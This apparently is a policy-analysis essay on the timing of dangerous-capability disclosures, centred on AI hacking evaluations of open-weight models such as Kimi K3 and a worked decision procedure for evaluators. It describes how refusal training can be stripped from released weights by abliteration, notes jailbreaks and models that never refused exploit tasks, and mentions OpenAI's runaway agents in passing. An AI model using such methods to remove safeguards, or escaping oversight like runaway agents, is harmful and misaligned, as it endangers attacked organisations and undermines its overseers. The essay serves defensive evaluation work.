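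Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on Saturday 5 December that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They said that the weaknesses don't affect the American post-quantum standards, are unrelated to Monday's paper and pose no immediate threat to the public.

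By then other people had already commented publicly. On the evening of 2 December, Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote on X that Cloudflare had been briefed on something that was "a big deal". Torpey (2026), in *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning*, quotes Prince's advice to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main kinds of public-key encryption. Asked whether a common version of RSA had been cracked, Prince replied, "There are things worse than that," and later deleted the reply. Within hours he softened the message, writing that "we have time".

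Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves to authorise payments, hit its lowest price of the week before the companies' statement appeared. The first two prices below come from Torpey, the next two from 凤凰网's *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the cryptocurrency site CoinDesk, and the last from Tangermann's *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography* (2026).

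| When | Bitcoin price |
|---|---|
| 2 December, shortly after Prince's posts | About $59,300 |
| 3 December, morning | About $50,900 |
| Lowest point of the week | About $41,400 |
| After the joint statement of 5 December | $44,600 |
| 7 December | About $46,500 |

Secrecy was probably not the only cause of the fall. Bitcoin had been falling since early September, and many traders had borrowed to invest, so falling prices forced them to sell. Coins also moved that week from four wallets untouched since about 2010, which made traders more nervous. More detail might even have made the fall worse. Nobody has confirmed that the weakness affects the type of elliptic curve that Bitcoin uses, but if it does, saying so would have given owners a better reason to sell.

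The secrecy also did not hide everything. The NSA's technical advice listed algorithms that organisations should look for in their systems. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, published the same day, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda noticed that the list covered the common 256-bit elliptic curves but not the larger P-384 curve or RSA, and concluded that 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

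Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, read the same list less confidently. The NSA's earlier guidance already approved P-384 and RSA with long keys, so the list might have looked the same without any new attack. If Valsorda is right, the NSA revealed the target while telling defenders what to replace. If not, a respected expert led many engineers to worry about the wrong thing. Torpey reports that OpenAI's research chief had told staff to stop using its AI on the mathematical problems underlying RSA and elliptic curves, which may be another clue.

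The missing names also matter to defenders. Valsorda and Hurst both want organisations to move to post-quantum methods quickly, whichever reading is correct. For systems that can't switch for months, Valsorda suggests P-384 or RSA as a temporary substitute, which would be poor advice if the undisclosed attack worked on RSA. But naming the algorithm would show every rival laboratory with a strong model where to search, long before most organisations had finished switching. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and the British deadline for the highest-priority systems is the end of 2030.

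The case for withholding the methods is much stronger, because publishing them in December could have given attackers a working attack on systems that people rely on. By contrast, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which Anthropic published in July, described one attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a weakened form of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected a system in use, so publishing the details endangered nobody. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack was easy to verify because anyone could run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovered the keys.

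The companies could still have spoken earlier. Ruling out the post-quantum standards and Monday's paper gave attackers very little, and both facts were presumably as true on 2 December as on the 5th. If the companies had published their statement alongside the NSA's warning, the public would have known more when Prince posted. That might not have prevented the panic, since the government had already said publicly, before his posts, that there was no immediate and widespread threat.

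A trusted outsider who has seen the evidence can also vouch for a finding without revealing it. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, that it concerned algorithms in current use and that criminals were unlikely to be able to exploit it. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he had learned of it through classified channels and declined to name the algorithms. His statement gave security managers independent grounds to start work, although Bitcoin's price kept falling.

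## Findings about models whose weights will be released

Anthropic and OpenAI could take their time over the cryptographic weaknesses because the models that found them were unreleased and ran only on computers the companies controlled. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights will lose that control on a known date. A dangerous-capability finding can reduce what attackers get from the model only if it arrives before then, while the developer can still postpone the release, retrain the model or keep the weights private.

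### Why a weight release is final

Filters, monitoring and account bans work only when a company controls access to the model, so they don't stop people who run it themselves. The remaining protection is mostly refusal training, which AISI says anyone with the weights can often reverse easily. One method, called abliteration, finds the pattern of activity inside the model that goes with refusing and removes it. CAISI used only prompts to test how well GLM-5.2 resisted misuse, so it described its results as a lower bound.

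A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In October 2026, AISI reported that this was an effective safeguard for downloadable protein models, but that someone might be able to undo it by training the model further.

The cost of running an open-weight model gives limited protection against misuse. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so many people will use it through a hosting company that could watch for misuse. But an attacker can rent servers and run the model on them directly. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

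The permanence of released weights is also part of their appeal. A hospital can run a downloadable model without sending patient records to anyone, and the developer can't later withdraw or change it. Defenders use these models too. Hugging Face relied partly on them when it dealt with OpenAI's runaway agents, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Delaying a weight release withholds these benefits, so an evaluator who wants a delay needs a finding precise enough to justify it.

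### The Kimi K3 report

Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3 to the public on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. During those eleven days, outsiders could use the model while Moonshot could still change its plans. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint report on 23 July, four days before the deadline.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
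| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, complete runs out of 10 | 1 | Not stated | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The last stage of an ExploitBench task is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 did not reach this stage in any of the 41 tasks, but with a sample this small, its true success rate could still be as high as 9%.

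The most important result is Kimi K3's single complete run of The Last Ones, which only four models, all closed, had finished before. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself if someone directed it to and gave it network access. The 95% interval for its success rate is 0.3% to 45%, but someone who has downloaded the model can keep trying without a provider closing their account.

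According to TechInformed, the steps in an attack are unequal, and the later ones need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. Kimi K3's average of 17 steps therefore doesn't mean that it gets through half an attack.

Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting either the exploits or the network attack. Anyone willing to use Moonshot's service could therefore have got much of this help from 16 July onward. Releasing the weights made the help permanently available and let people use it without the risk of being watched or cut off.

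### What limited the tests

UK AISI and CAISI called their Kimi K3 results preliminary. They ran only a selection of tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", but didn't say what these were. Their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone, whereas the estimates for other models used more tasks and more kinds of hacking. CAISI avoided this problem with GLM-5.2 only because the weights had already been released.

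The tests may also have underestimated the model's abilities. AISI had acknowledged that its setup probably underestimates downloadable models slightly, because it doesn't tailor its methods to them. Each attempt on the range stopped at 100 million tokens. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes how a higher limit helped OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex in tests by Lyptus Research. With 2 million tokens, the model could handle hacking tasks that take a person about 3.1 hours, and with 10 million it could handle tasks that take 10.5 hours. Outsiders couldn't retrain Kimi K3 for hacking until they had the weights, so the July tests couldn't show how capable a determined group might make it.

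Some of the comparisons are hard to check, partly because the American models are unnamed. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report six days earlier, compared with 24% in the new one. The best American model in the earlier report scored 57.2%, far below the new average of 76%. The institutes may have used newer American models and different settings, but they didn't explain either change.

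The report's web page was updated on 12 August but has no note of what changed, so readers have to compare it with earlier coverage. The headline figures stayed the same. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gave identical ExploitBench results on 24 July, and The Decoder's early coverage gave the same results for the range. The updated page still describes the restricted set of tests, so it doesn't seem to include any run on the released weights. AISI had said it would test Kimi K3 on its usual tasks once it could download the model, but its list of posts on 25 November contained no such result.

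### One working day

A company that read the report on Thursday had Friday and the weekend before Moonshot released the weights on 27 July (Callahan, 2026, *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'*), so the finding did not delay the release. According to TechInformed, the licence requires some companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement, and some large products to display Moonshot's branding. These are commercial terms, and a criminal would ignore them. It is unclear whether Moonshot adjusted the safeguards during the four days, but users could have removed any improvement. Only delaying the release or retraining the model to be worse at hacking would have made much difference.

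Defenders couldn't do much by Monday either, since four days of warning removes only 12% of the exposure by the earlier calculation, even if everyone works through the weekend. Software makers were already patching at record rates after the Five Eyes warning in June, so any response to this particular report would be hard to detect.

Officials presented the result in a way that gave companies little reason to hurry. UK AISI and CAISI's first finding was that Kimi K3 performed "significantly below the most recent frontier cyber-capable models". AISI also said in its one-line summary that the model trailed the leading American models. Shen reported that the result challenged Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese open models.

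Officials who care about which country leads in AI will compare Kimi K3 with the strongest closed models, but a small company needs to know what an attacker could do to it the following week. The report gave this information near the bottom of the page, in the passage on small and weakly defended networks. The institutes could have opened by saying that, from Monday, anyone could download a model that sometimes takes over a small simulated network.

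In April, the AI Security Institute had described Claude Mythos Preview in very similar terms. That model finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while Kimi K3 finished it in 1 of 10 and averaged 17. The difference in completions could be chance: if the two models were equally reliable, Mythos Preview would get at least three of the four successes about 29% of the time. Its higher average suggests that it was better, though perhaps not by much. British ministers wrote to businesses about Mythos Preview. About 15 weeks later, the public learned of Kimi K3's somewhat weaker version of the same ability mainly as a sign that China was behind.

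### Reports that came after the weights

Even with its four-day lead, the Kimi K3 report was unusually early.

| Model | Weights released | Findings published | Published relative to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2025, by OpenAI | Same day |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025, by CAISI | 36 days after |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026, by CAISI | After |
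| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026, by CAISI | 31 days after |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 23 July 2026, by UK AISI and CAISI | 4 days before |

The delay over Kimi K2 Thinking probably did little harm. CAISI (2025) found that the model was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It scored 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, while GPT-5 scored 73.5%. Waiting also let CAISI measure how widely the model had spread. People downloaded it less than 5% as often in its first month as they downloaded gpt-oss in its first month. This figure is useful, although an attacker needs only one copy.

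Its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro was more contentious. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the best American ones, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. Model *i* has an ability *θᵢ*, task *j* has a difficulty *δⱼ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*δⱼ* − *θᵢ*)).

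CAISI fits these values to all the results and reports ability on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro got 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. The lag is the time since American models reached V4 Pro's level. CAISI matched V4 Pro with GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked as good as American models that were only two months old.

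In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) objected that three of CAISI's nine tests accounted for the large gap. CAISI ran its hacking test on only some of the tasks and estimated the rest, kept its software test private, and scored a reasoning test differently from the public leaderboard. On Epoch AI's index, which applies a similar statistical method to other benchmarks, the gap had stayed between three and seven months since DeepSeek R1. Brand and Lambert also thought that both measures gave models simpler tools than the ones developers train them to use. Brand thinks open models are closer to the best closed ones than Lambert does.

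CAISI has a good answer to part of this criticism. It chose its tests before it saw the results, and a developer can't train a model on tests that only the agency has seen. A poor score on a private test may mean that the public scores overstate the model's ability. The objection to the hacking score is stronger, because V4 Pro's 32% was partly an estimate. In AISI's own hacking tests, V4 Pro was about five months behind on short tasks, but on the cyber range it did worse than a non-leading Anthropic model released seven months earlier. So eight months may be a fair figure for general ability, but defenders shouldn't count on having that long before a downloadable model can hack as well as a closed one.

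CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 also found a weakness that Z.ai could address in its next model but not in the copies people already had. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten exploit-development tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI got no refusals on its offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks. Both results make sense if the model detects malicious intent only when a request makes it obvious.

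### Testing the worst case first

Sam Altman postponed the release of OpenAI's gpt-oss in July 2025 to allow more safety tests, noting that the company couldn't pull the weights back once they were out. For its worst-case tests, OpenAI retrained one version of the model by rewarding it for solving hacking puzzles. It trained another, with access to web browsing, on tasks related to creating biological threats.

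The retrained versions of gpt-oss still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" risk level in both subjects. OpenAI also compared them with other downloadable models and concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biology capabilities already available. It published the tests with the weights and said the results contributed to its decision to release.

This kind of test suits a weight release because it measures what the model could do after attackers modified it. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and outsiders saw the results on release day, too late to use them to argue for a delay. The worst case also gets worse over time, because attackers still have the 2025 weights and can retrain them with methods and data that become available later.

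When evaluators compare a model with those people can already download, the baseline can also rise quickly. Between June and July 2026, the best downloadable model went from step 11 to step 17 on The Last Ones. If each developer only has to show that its model is not much more dangerous than the last one, downloadable models could become very dangerous without any single release seeming to add much danger. An evaluator can avoid this by also comparing the model with a fixed level of harm, such as taking over a small undefended network.

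### How the lag is measured

AISI got the two ends of the 4-to-7-month range for the diffusion lag from different tests, so the range is not a margin of error.

The lower figure comes from 70 short hacking tasks that AISI gave to models, with five attempts per task. A data analyst might manage the easiest, while the hardest need more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from The Last Ones, with ten attempts per model. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, and finished level with Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2.

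AISI considers the range result weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. But a complete attack is closer to what a victim would face, so it isn't clear which figure to use. AISI's earlier estimate of 6 to 10 months came from internal tests of models released between January and September 2025.

Other groups get similar estimates for hacking. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research used 291 tasks and found that open models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones. Barry estimated the gap by comparing GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

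These estimates of the lag depend on the date from which it is counted back. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a closed model had first reached each open model's score on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), counts its 6 to 7 months back from October. GLM-5.3's weights had already been out for some time by then, so the lag when they were released would have been shorter.

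| Ability measured | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks | AISI, July 2026 | 4 months |
| A whole simulated attack | AISI, July 2026 | Nearly 7 months |
| Hacking, 291 tasks | Lyptus Research | 5.7 months |
| Hacking, combined index | Barry, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| General ability | Raschka, December 2026 | 3 months |

Epoch AI estimates that open models' general capabilities have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, so open models seem to be further behind in hacking than in other subjects. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder suggests this could explain the gap, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Fable's output would see plenty of good programming but little hacking. If this is right, safeguards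 on closed models also slow the spread of hacking ability to open ones. But the evidence is thin. The explanation rests on an accusation, and within weeks another Chinese model had come close to the American ones on hacking tests.

The same lag in months also represents a bigger gap in ability when progress is faster, so the lag alone doesn't show how large the gap is. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every *D* months, a closed model with a lead of *L* months can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long. With AISI's February estimate of 4.7 months for *D*, a four-month lead means tasks 1.8 times as long, and a seven-month lead 2.8 times.

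### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

AISI's April report on Mythos Preview also served as an early warning about a downloadable model that didn't exist yet. It gave defenders much more time to prepare than the Kimi K3 report did.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, higher than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, it ranked behind only those two among the models Z.ai tested. Z.ai at first gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai held back the weights while it completed safety work.

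Findings could have changed the outcome during that period, but some came too late. Lee showed that GLM-5.3 could turn unshipped Firefox fixes into working exploits, but Epoch AI published the result after the weights were released. If one of Z.ai's partners had run the same test in August, Z.ai could have considered the result.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judges that GLM-5.3 reached the level of Mythos Preview. Lambert reports that its weights had been out for over a month by early or mid-October, which puts their release about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Barry's estimate of 6 to 7 months is consistent with this, since counting back from mid-October gives mid-March to mid-April. AISI had declined to predict that open models would repeat the April jump on the usual schedule, but it looks as though one did. Anyone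 who started work after reading AISI's report in April had more than four months before a comparable model was available to download.

Lambert argued in an earlier post that the April warnings were exaggerated, because little had visibly changed since GLM-5.3's release. Lambert also argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April. On 30 October, Lambert still largely held this view but was nervous about it after a month of critical flaws in widely used software.

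A fairly quiet September can't show what GLM-5.3's abilities would have done in April, because defenders had spent five months preparing before it arrived. Anthropic's partners had searched their code, and software makers had issued record numbers of patches. The agents that attacked print-management servers from 31 August ran on a downloadable model, so September wasn't entirely quiet either. Lambert's stronger point is that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox case, for example, an attacker still has to get victims to visit a malicious website.

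An evaluator who reports on a closed model can also estimate when a downloadable model will match it. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, so a lag of 4 to 7 months would put a downloadable equivalent between early January and early April 2027. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, the range is mid-March to mid-June 2027. These ranges assume that open developers can match a large jump in capability as quickly as they did with Mythos Preview, and that they will still publish the weights. The evaluator can't name the future model or describe its safeguards, so the estimate doesn't replace tests of that model.

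### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo

Moonshot has since shown that a developer may limit a model's hacking ability before releasing the weights. On 24 October it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised the weights by 4 November. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed hacking-related material from the training data and practice environments but kept general coding skills. The July report may have influenced this decision, but Moonshot had other reasons. The week before the announcement, China had proposed to ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and to restrict AI tools that find software flaws.

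Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If "absolute" includes closed models, this aim would still allow Moonshot to release the weights of a model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra.

In its launch announcement for K3.1 Pro, Moonshot described how it had measured and reduced the model's ability to write exploits. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls this frank and unusual for a launch announcement, but notes that nobody outside the company could check the figures before the weights came out. The most useful independent test would be to measure how much retraining on hacking data it takes to restore the missing ability. AISI's result on protein models suggests that such retraining might work, though those models are very different from K3.1 Pro. As of 25 November, AISI had listed no evaluation of K3.1 Pro.

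Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, so anyone can now download it. On Raschka's general index, Ergo scores about as well as Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic switched off in June after the government's order. Ergo may be much worse at hacking than Fable 5, since a general score doesn't measure that. If an evaluator now finds that Ergo is just as good at hacking, Amazon can't switch off the copies people have already downloaded.

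## A procedure for choosing the date, with a worked example

A published finding is nearly as hard to take back as a set of weights. People who read in May that Heron can take over a small network may still believe it in August, even if the evaluator has withdrawn the claim. An evaluator can reduce the risk of a bad choice by settling the date in a fixed order:

1. Estimate when attackers will have the capability.
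2. Work out who can do something useful before then.
3. Check the result, and decide whether to wait for a second test.
4. Give private notice, with a date for publication.
5. Choose between a warning and a full report.
6. Publish.
7. Correct and update.

### Step 1: when attackers will have the capability

A thief could already have Heron's hacking ability. Other attackers will have it on 1 June if they can get round the safeguards, and certainly on 20 July, when the weights are released. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical model of release decisions, sets a separate date for each kind of attacker, the date when that attacker can first use an adequate substitute for the model. A state agency might steal the weights or buy access through a middleman, while an ordinary criminal may have to wait for a download.

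Several routes together bring the date forward a good deal. If they are independent and each is as likely to open on one day as on the next, their rates add up. Suppose that a comparable downloadable model is 165 days away on average, roughly the middle of AISI's range, a lasting jailbreak 365 days and a theft 730 days. The average wait for the first of them is

1 / (1/165 + 1/365 + 1/730) ≈ 98 days.

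An evaluator that planned only around the downloadable model would be more than two months out.

The evaluator should revise the estimate if the developer moves the release or somebody publishes a jailbreak. If the estimated date is too late, the first sign will probably be a downloadable model that reaches the same score earlier than expected, so the evaluator should run its test on each new downloadable model.

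### Step 2: who can act before then

The developer can act until the release, and a software maker can act if it has time to write a patch. A small company with no security staff may need months. Commey gives the chance that a selected defender finishes its protection before the attacker finds a substitute and before a private window of length *τ* runs out:

*P* = *μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

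Here *μ* is one divided by the defender's average time to finish, and *λ* is one divided by the attacker's average wait. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, so a year-long window works only 11% of the time. If defenders instead average 63 days, the figure Landolt and colleagues use for software fixes, and attackers average 165 days, a 30-day window works 35% of the time, a 90-day window 62%, and an unlimited window only 72%.

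The selected defenders also have to resemble the likely victims. Heron's forty security teams may protect themselves very well by June without helping any of the small companies Heron can attack. If the people at risk can't act during a private window, extending it doesn't help them, and the evaluator should either publish sooner or press the developer to delay the release. To check its guess about whether they can act, the evaluator can phone ten of these small companies two weeks after the warning. If eight haven't started protecting themselves, they needed more time or clearer advice.

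### Step 3: publish now or wait for a second test

The evaluator should first confirm which checkpoint it tested and look for faults in the test. A second team could settle the remaining doubt by repeating the work, but that takes time.

Let *q* be the chance that the finding is true and *f* the harm from a false alarm, including wasted work and lost trust. Let *B*(now) and *B*(later) be the net benefit of publishing a true finding at each date, compared with never publishing it. Assume for now that the second test is conclusive, so an evaluator who waits never publishes a false finding.

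| | If the finding is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | *B*(now) | −*f* |
| Wait for the second test | *B*(later) | 0 |

On average, publishing now is worth *q* × *B*(now) − (1 − *q*) × *f*, and waiting is worth *q* × *B*(later). Publishing now is therefore better when

*q*/(1 − *q*) > *f* / (*B*(now) − *B*(later)).

The left side is the odds that the finding is true. The right side is the harm from a false alarm divided by the harm from delaying a true one. If delaying a true warning would do no harm, the evaluator should wait, however sure it is of the finding.

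The best guide to *q* is the evaluator's own record of how many preliminary findings held up in a second test. The disagreements Reuel and colleagues found between organisations' scores are a poor substitute, because two scores can differ by more than 5% and still support the same warning. An evaluator with no record should write down its estimate before the second test starts. If only half of the findings it rated at 80% hold up, it has been publishing too early.

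### The rule with numbers

All the inputs in this example are invented. Without a warning, attackers do 100 units of harm, spread evenly over the 180 days after they gain the capability. Defenders who get a warning finish protecting themselves over 63 days, as in the earlier exposure formula. A false alarm does 30 units of harm. The developer's response to publication has a benefit of 8 units, but only if the finding comes out before release. Publication also helps attackers, which adds 10 units of harm if it comes early and 5 if it comes later.

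One model's weights become public on release day. The other is a closed model with good safeguards, and attackers have to wait 120 days after release for a downloadable equivalent. The evaluator can publish 30 days before release, or wait for the second test and publish on release day.

| | Open, 30 days before | Open, at release | Closed, 30 days before | Closed, at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
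| Days of warning before attackers have it | 30 | 0 | 150 | 120 |
| Harm prevented | 95.2 | 82.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Developer's response | +8 | 0 | +8 | 0 |
| Help to attackers | −10 | −5 | −10 | −5 |
| Net benefit | 93.2 | 77.5 | 98 | 95 |

With a 30-day warning, the exposure formula gives 8.6 full-exposure days, which is 4.8% of 180 days. The warning therefore prevents 95.2 of the 100 units of harm.

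For the open model, the loss from delay is 93.2 − 77.5 = 15.7. The odds have to exceed 30/15.7 = 1.91, so the evaluator should publish early if it is more than about 66% sure. For the closed model, the loss from delay is only 3, so the odds have to exceed 10 and the evaluator should wait unless it is more than about 91% sure.

The cost of a false alarm is the input that people are most likely to dispute:

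| Cost of a false alarm (*f*) | Open model: publish early above | Closed model: publish early above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 63% |
| 10 | 39% | 77% |
| 30 | 66% | 91% |
| 60 | 79% | 95% |
| 100 | 86% | 97% |

An evaluator that is 80% sure should publish early on the open model unless a false alarm would do more than about 63 units of harm. On the closed model, it should publish early only if a false alarm would do less than 12 units of harm.

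If the closed model's safeguards fail on release day, attackers don't have to wait 120 days. The closed model then has the same values as the open one, and the threshold drops from 91% to 66%. The evaluator won't know in advance whether the safeguards will fail, but at 80% confidence and *f* = 30, it should publish early if it puts the chance of failure above about 35%. An evaluator that keeps finding universal jailbreaks within hours, as AISI did with GPT-5.6, might well put the chance higher.

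For the closed model, publishing early is worth 3 units more than waiting only because of the developer's response, which adds 8 units, while the extra help to attackers subtracts 5. If the developer would do nothing more than it had already done on private notice, early publication would be worth 90 and later publication 95, so the evaluator should wait even if it is certain. For the open model, the same assumption would only raise the threshold to about 80%.

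A quick second test also changes the answer. If another team could repeat the open-model test in ten days, the evaluator could still publish 20 days before release. Assuming the developer could still respond and attackers would get the same help, the loss from waiting would be only 3.4 units, and the evaluator should wait unless it was about 90% sure. Arranging a second team before testing starts may do more good than arguing about the date afterwards.

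### Step 4: private notice with a date

The evaluator can give private notice before the second test, because a false alarm among a dozen people does little harm. The notice should contain the result, the test conditions, the publication date and the events that would change that date. For an unreleased model, the evaluator should set the date by counting back from the release, not forward from the notice as Project Zero does.

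*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests terms that suit this step, although they were written for evaluators working inside a developer's offices. The developer sees the draft and may redact sensitive information, but can't remove a finding just for being unflattering. The evaluator states whether any redaction affects the conclusions. A named senior employee is accountable for the response, and serious disagreements go to the board or another oversight body. If that doesn't resolve them, the evaluator goes to the government.

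Governments and companies have bargained over how long private access should last. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis of the June order by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that some industry officials had pushed for 14 days instead of the eventual 30. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, ends the 30 days with the release to other "trusted partners". For Heron, the period would run from 3 April to 3 May, ending four weeks before the general release.

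Evidence of real misuse should shorten the notice period. A postponed launch can justify a longer one, unless the limited release has already exposed the model to attackers. If a journalist calls before the date, too many people probably knew about the finding, and the evaluator will need a statement ready. The December cryptography warning showed that even three days is long enough for a lot of speculation.

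### Step 5: a warning or a full report

Ovadya and Whittlestone distinguish three dangers in publishing. A report may contain a tool that someone can use directly (a product hazard) or information that a skilled person can build on (a data hazard), or it may draw attackers' attention to an idea (an attention hazard). Keeping quiet reduces the attention hazard but also removes the public concern that may push companies to fix the other two. They add that a scammer may have to persuade a boss that a new technique is worth the money. An authoritative outside test would make that easier, so even a bare warning from a government institute can help attackers.

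*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) proposes publishing aggregate results and giving the detailed evidence only to affected organisations and authorised reviewers, partly because developers could train later models on published prompts. Heron's evaluator could ask whether each detail would change what a defender does. A small company would act on learning that nobody was defending the network, but it has no use for the transcript.

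The evaluator can release more detail once the relevant flaws are patched or downloadable models have the same capability. The evaluator has probably published too little if companies write in to ask whether the warning applies to them. If an outsider rebuilds the attack from the report, the evaluator has published too much, and a correction won't help.

### Steps 6 and 7: publish, then keep the record straight

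On the morning of publication, the evaluator should check that the release date hasn't moved and that nobody has found a fault in the test. Either change would justify revising the text, and if the release has moved earlier, the evaluator should publish at once. The report should open with the evaluator's one-sentence summary. If journalists wrongly report that day that the model can break into any company, the summary was probably missing or badly written, and the evaluator should issue a clearer one the same day.

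A correction needs a date, a list of what changed and as much prominence as the original. Without that list, a company that acted on the first version can't easily tell whether it should do anything else, as with UK AISI and CAISI's Kimi K3 page. If people are still quoting a withdrawn figure a month later, the correction didn't reach them. A working jailbreak or a weight release is also a reason to update a published finding, because it changes what the old result means even if every number is still right.

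### Proposals for a central coordinator

An evaluator may not know which agencies or companies to tell in step 4. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), by O'Brien and colleagues, proposed a reporting system after interviews with 66 experts. In this system, a finder, such as a developer or an outside evaluator, discovers the capability. A coordinator, ideally inside the US government, receives the report and judges how serious the capability is. Defenders, including agencies, other AI companies and firms that make DNA to order, then act on the report.

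In the paper's hacking scenario, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts the US cybersecurity agency. The agency repeats the evaluation and informs the National Security Council while the developer tightens its security. Agencies then use the model to find and fix flaws in infrastructure. When a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve very little.

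The aim is to give defenders "maximal time" before the public hears. Defenders have that time only while attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. By that reasoning, a public warning does limited damage while access is restricted, because attackers who hear it still can't get the model. Maximal secrecy is therefore hard to justify for a well-guarded closed model, particularly when most of the people who need to prepare are outside the system. The scenario's year is also longer than AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking.

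O'Brien and colleagues listed gaps in the 2024 arrangements that still matter. Nobody had set deadlines for reporting, and a contracted evaluator that disagreed with a company about a finding's severity had no way to settle the dispute. Fixing the publication date in advance makes the second problem less serious, because the report can come out on that date with both opinions in it.

Later proposals changed who would coordinate. Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, in *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, recommend the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) favours centres that send reports to subscribers. Meta, for example, might subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency to any reports about cybersecurity.

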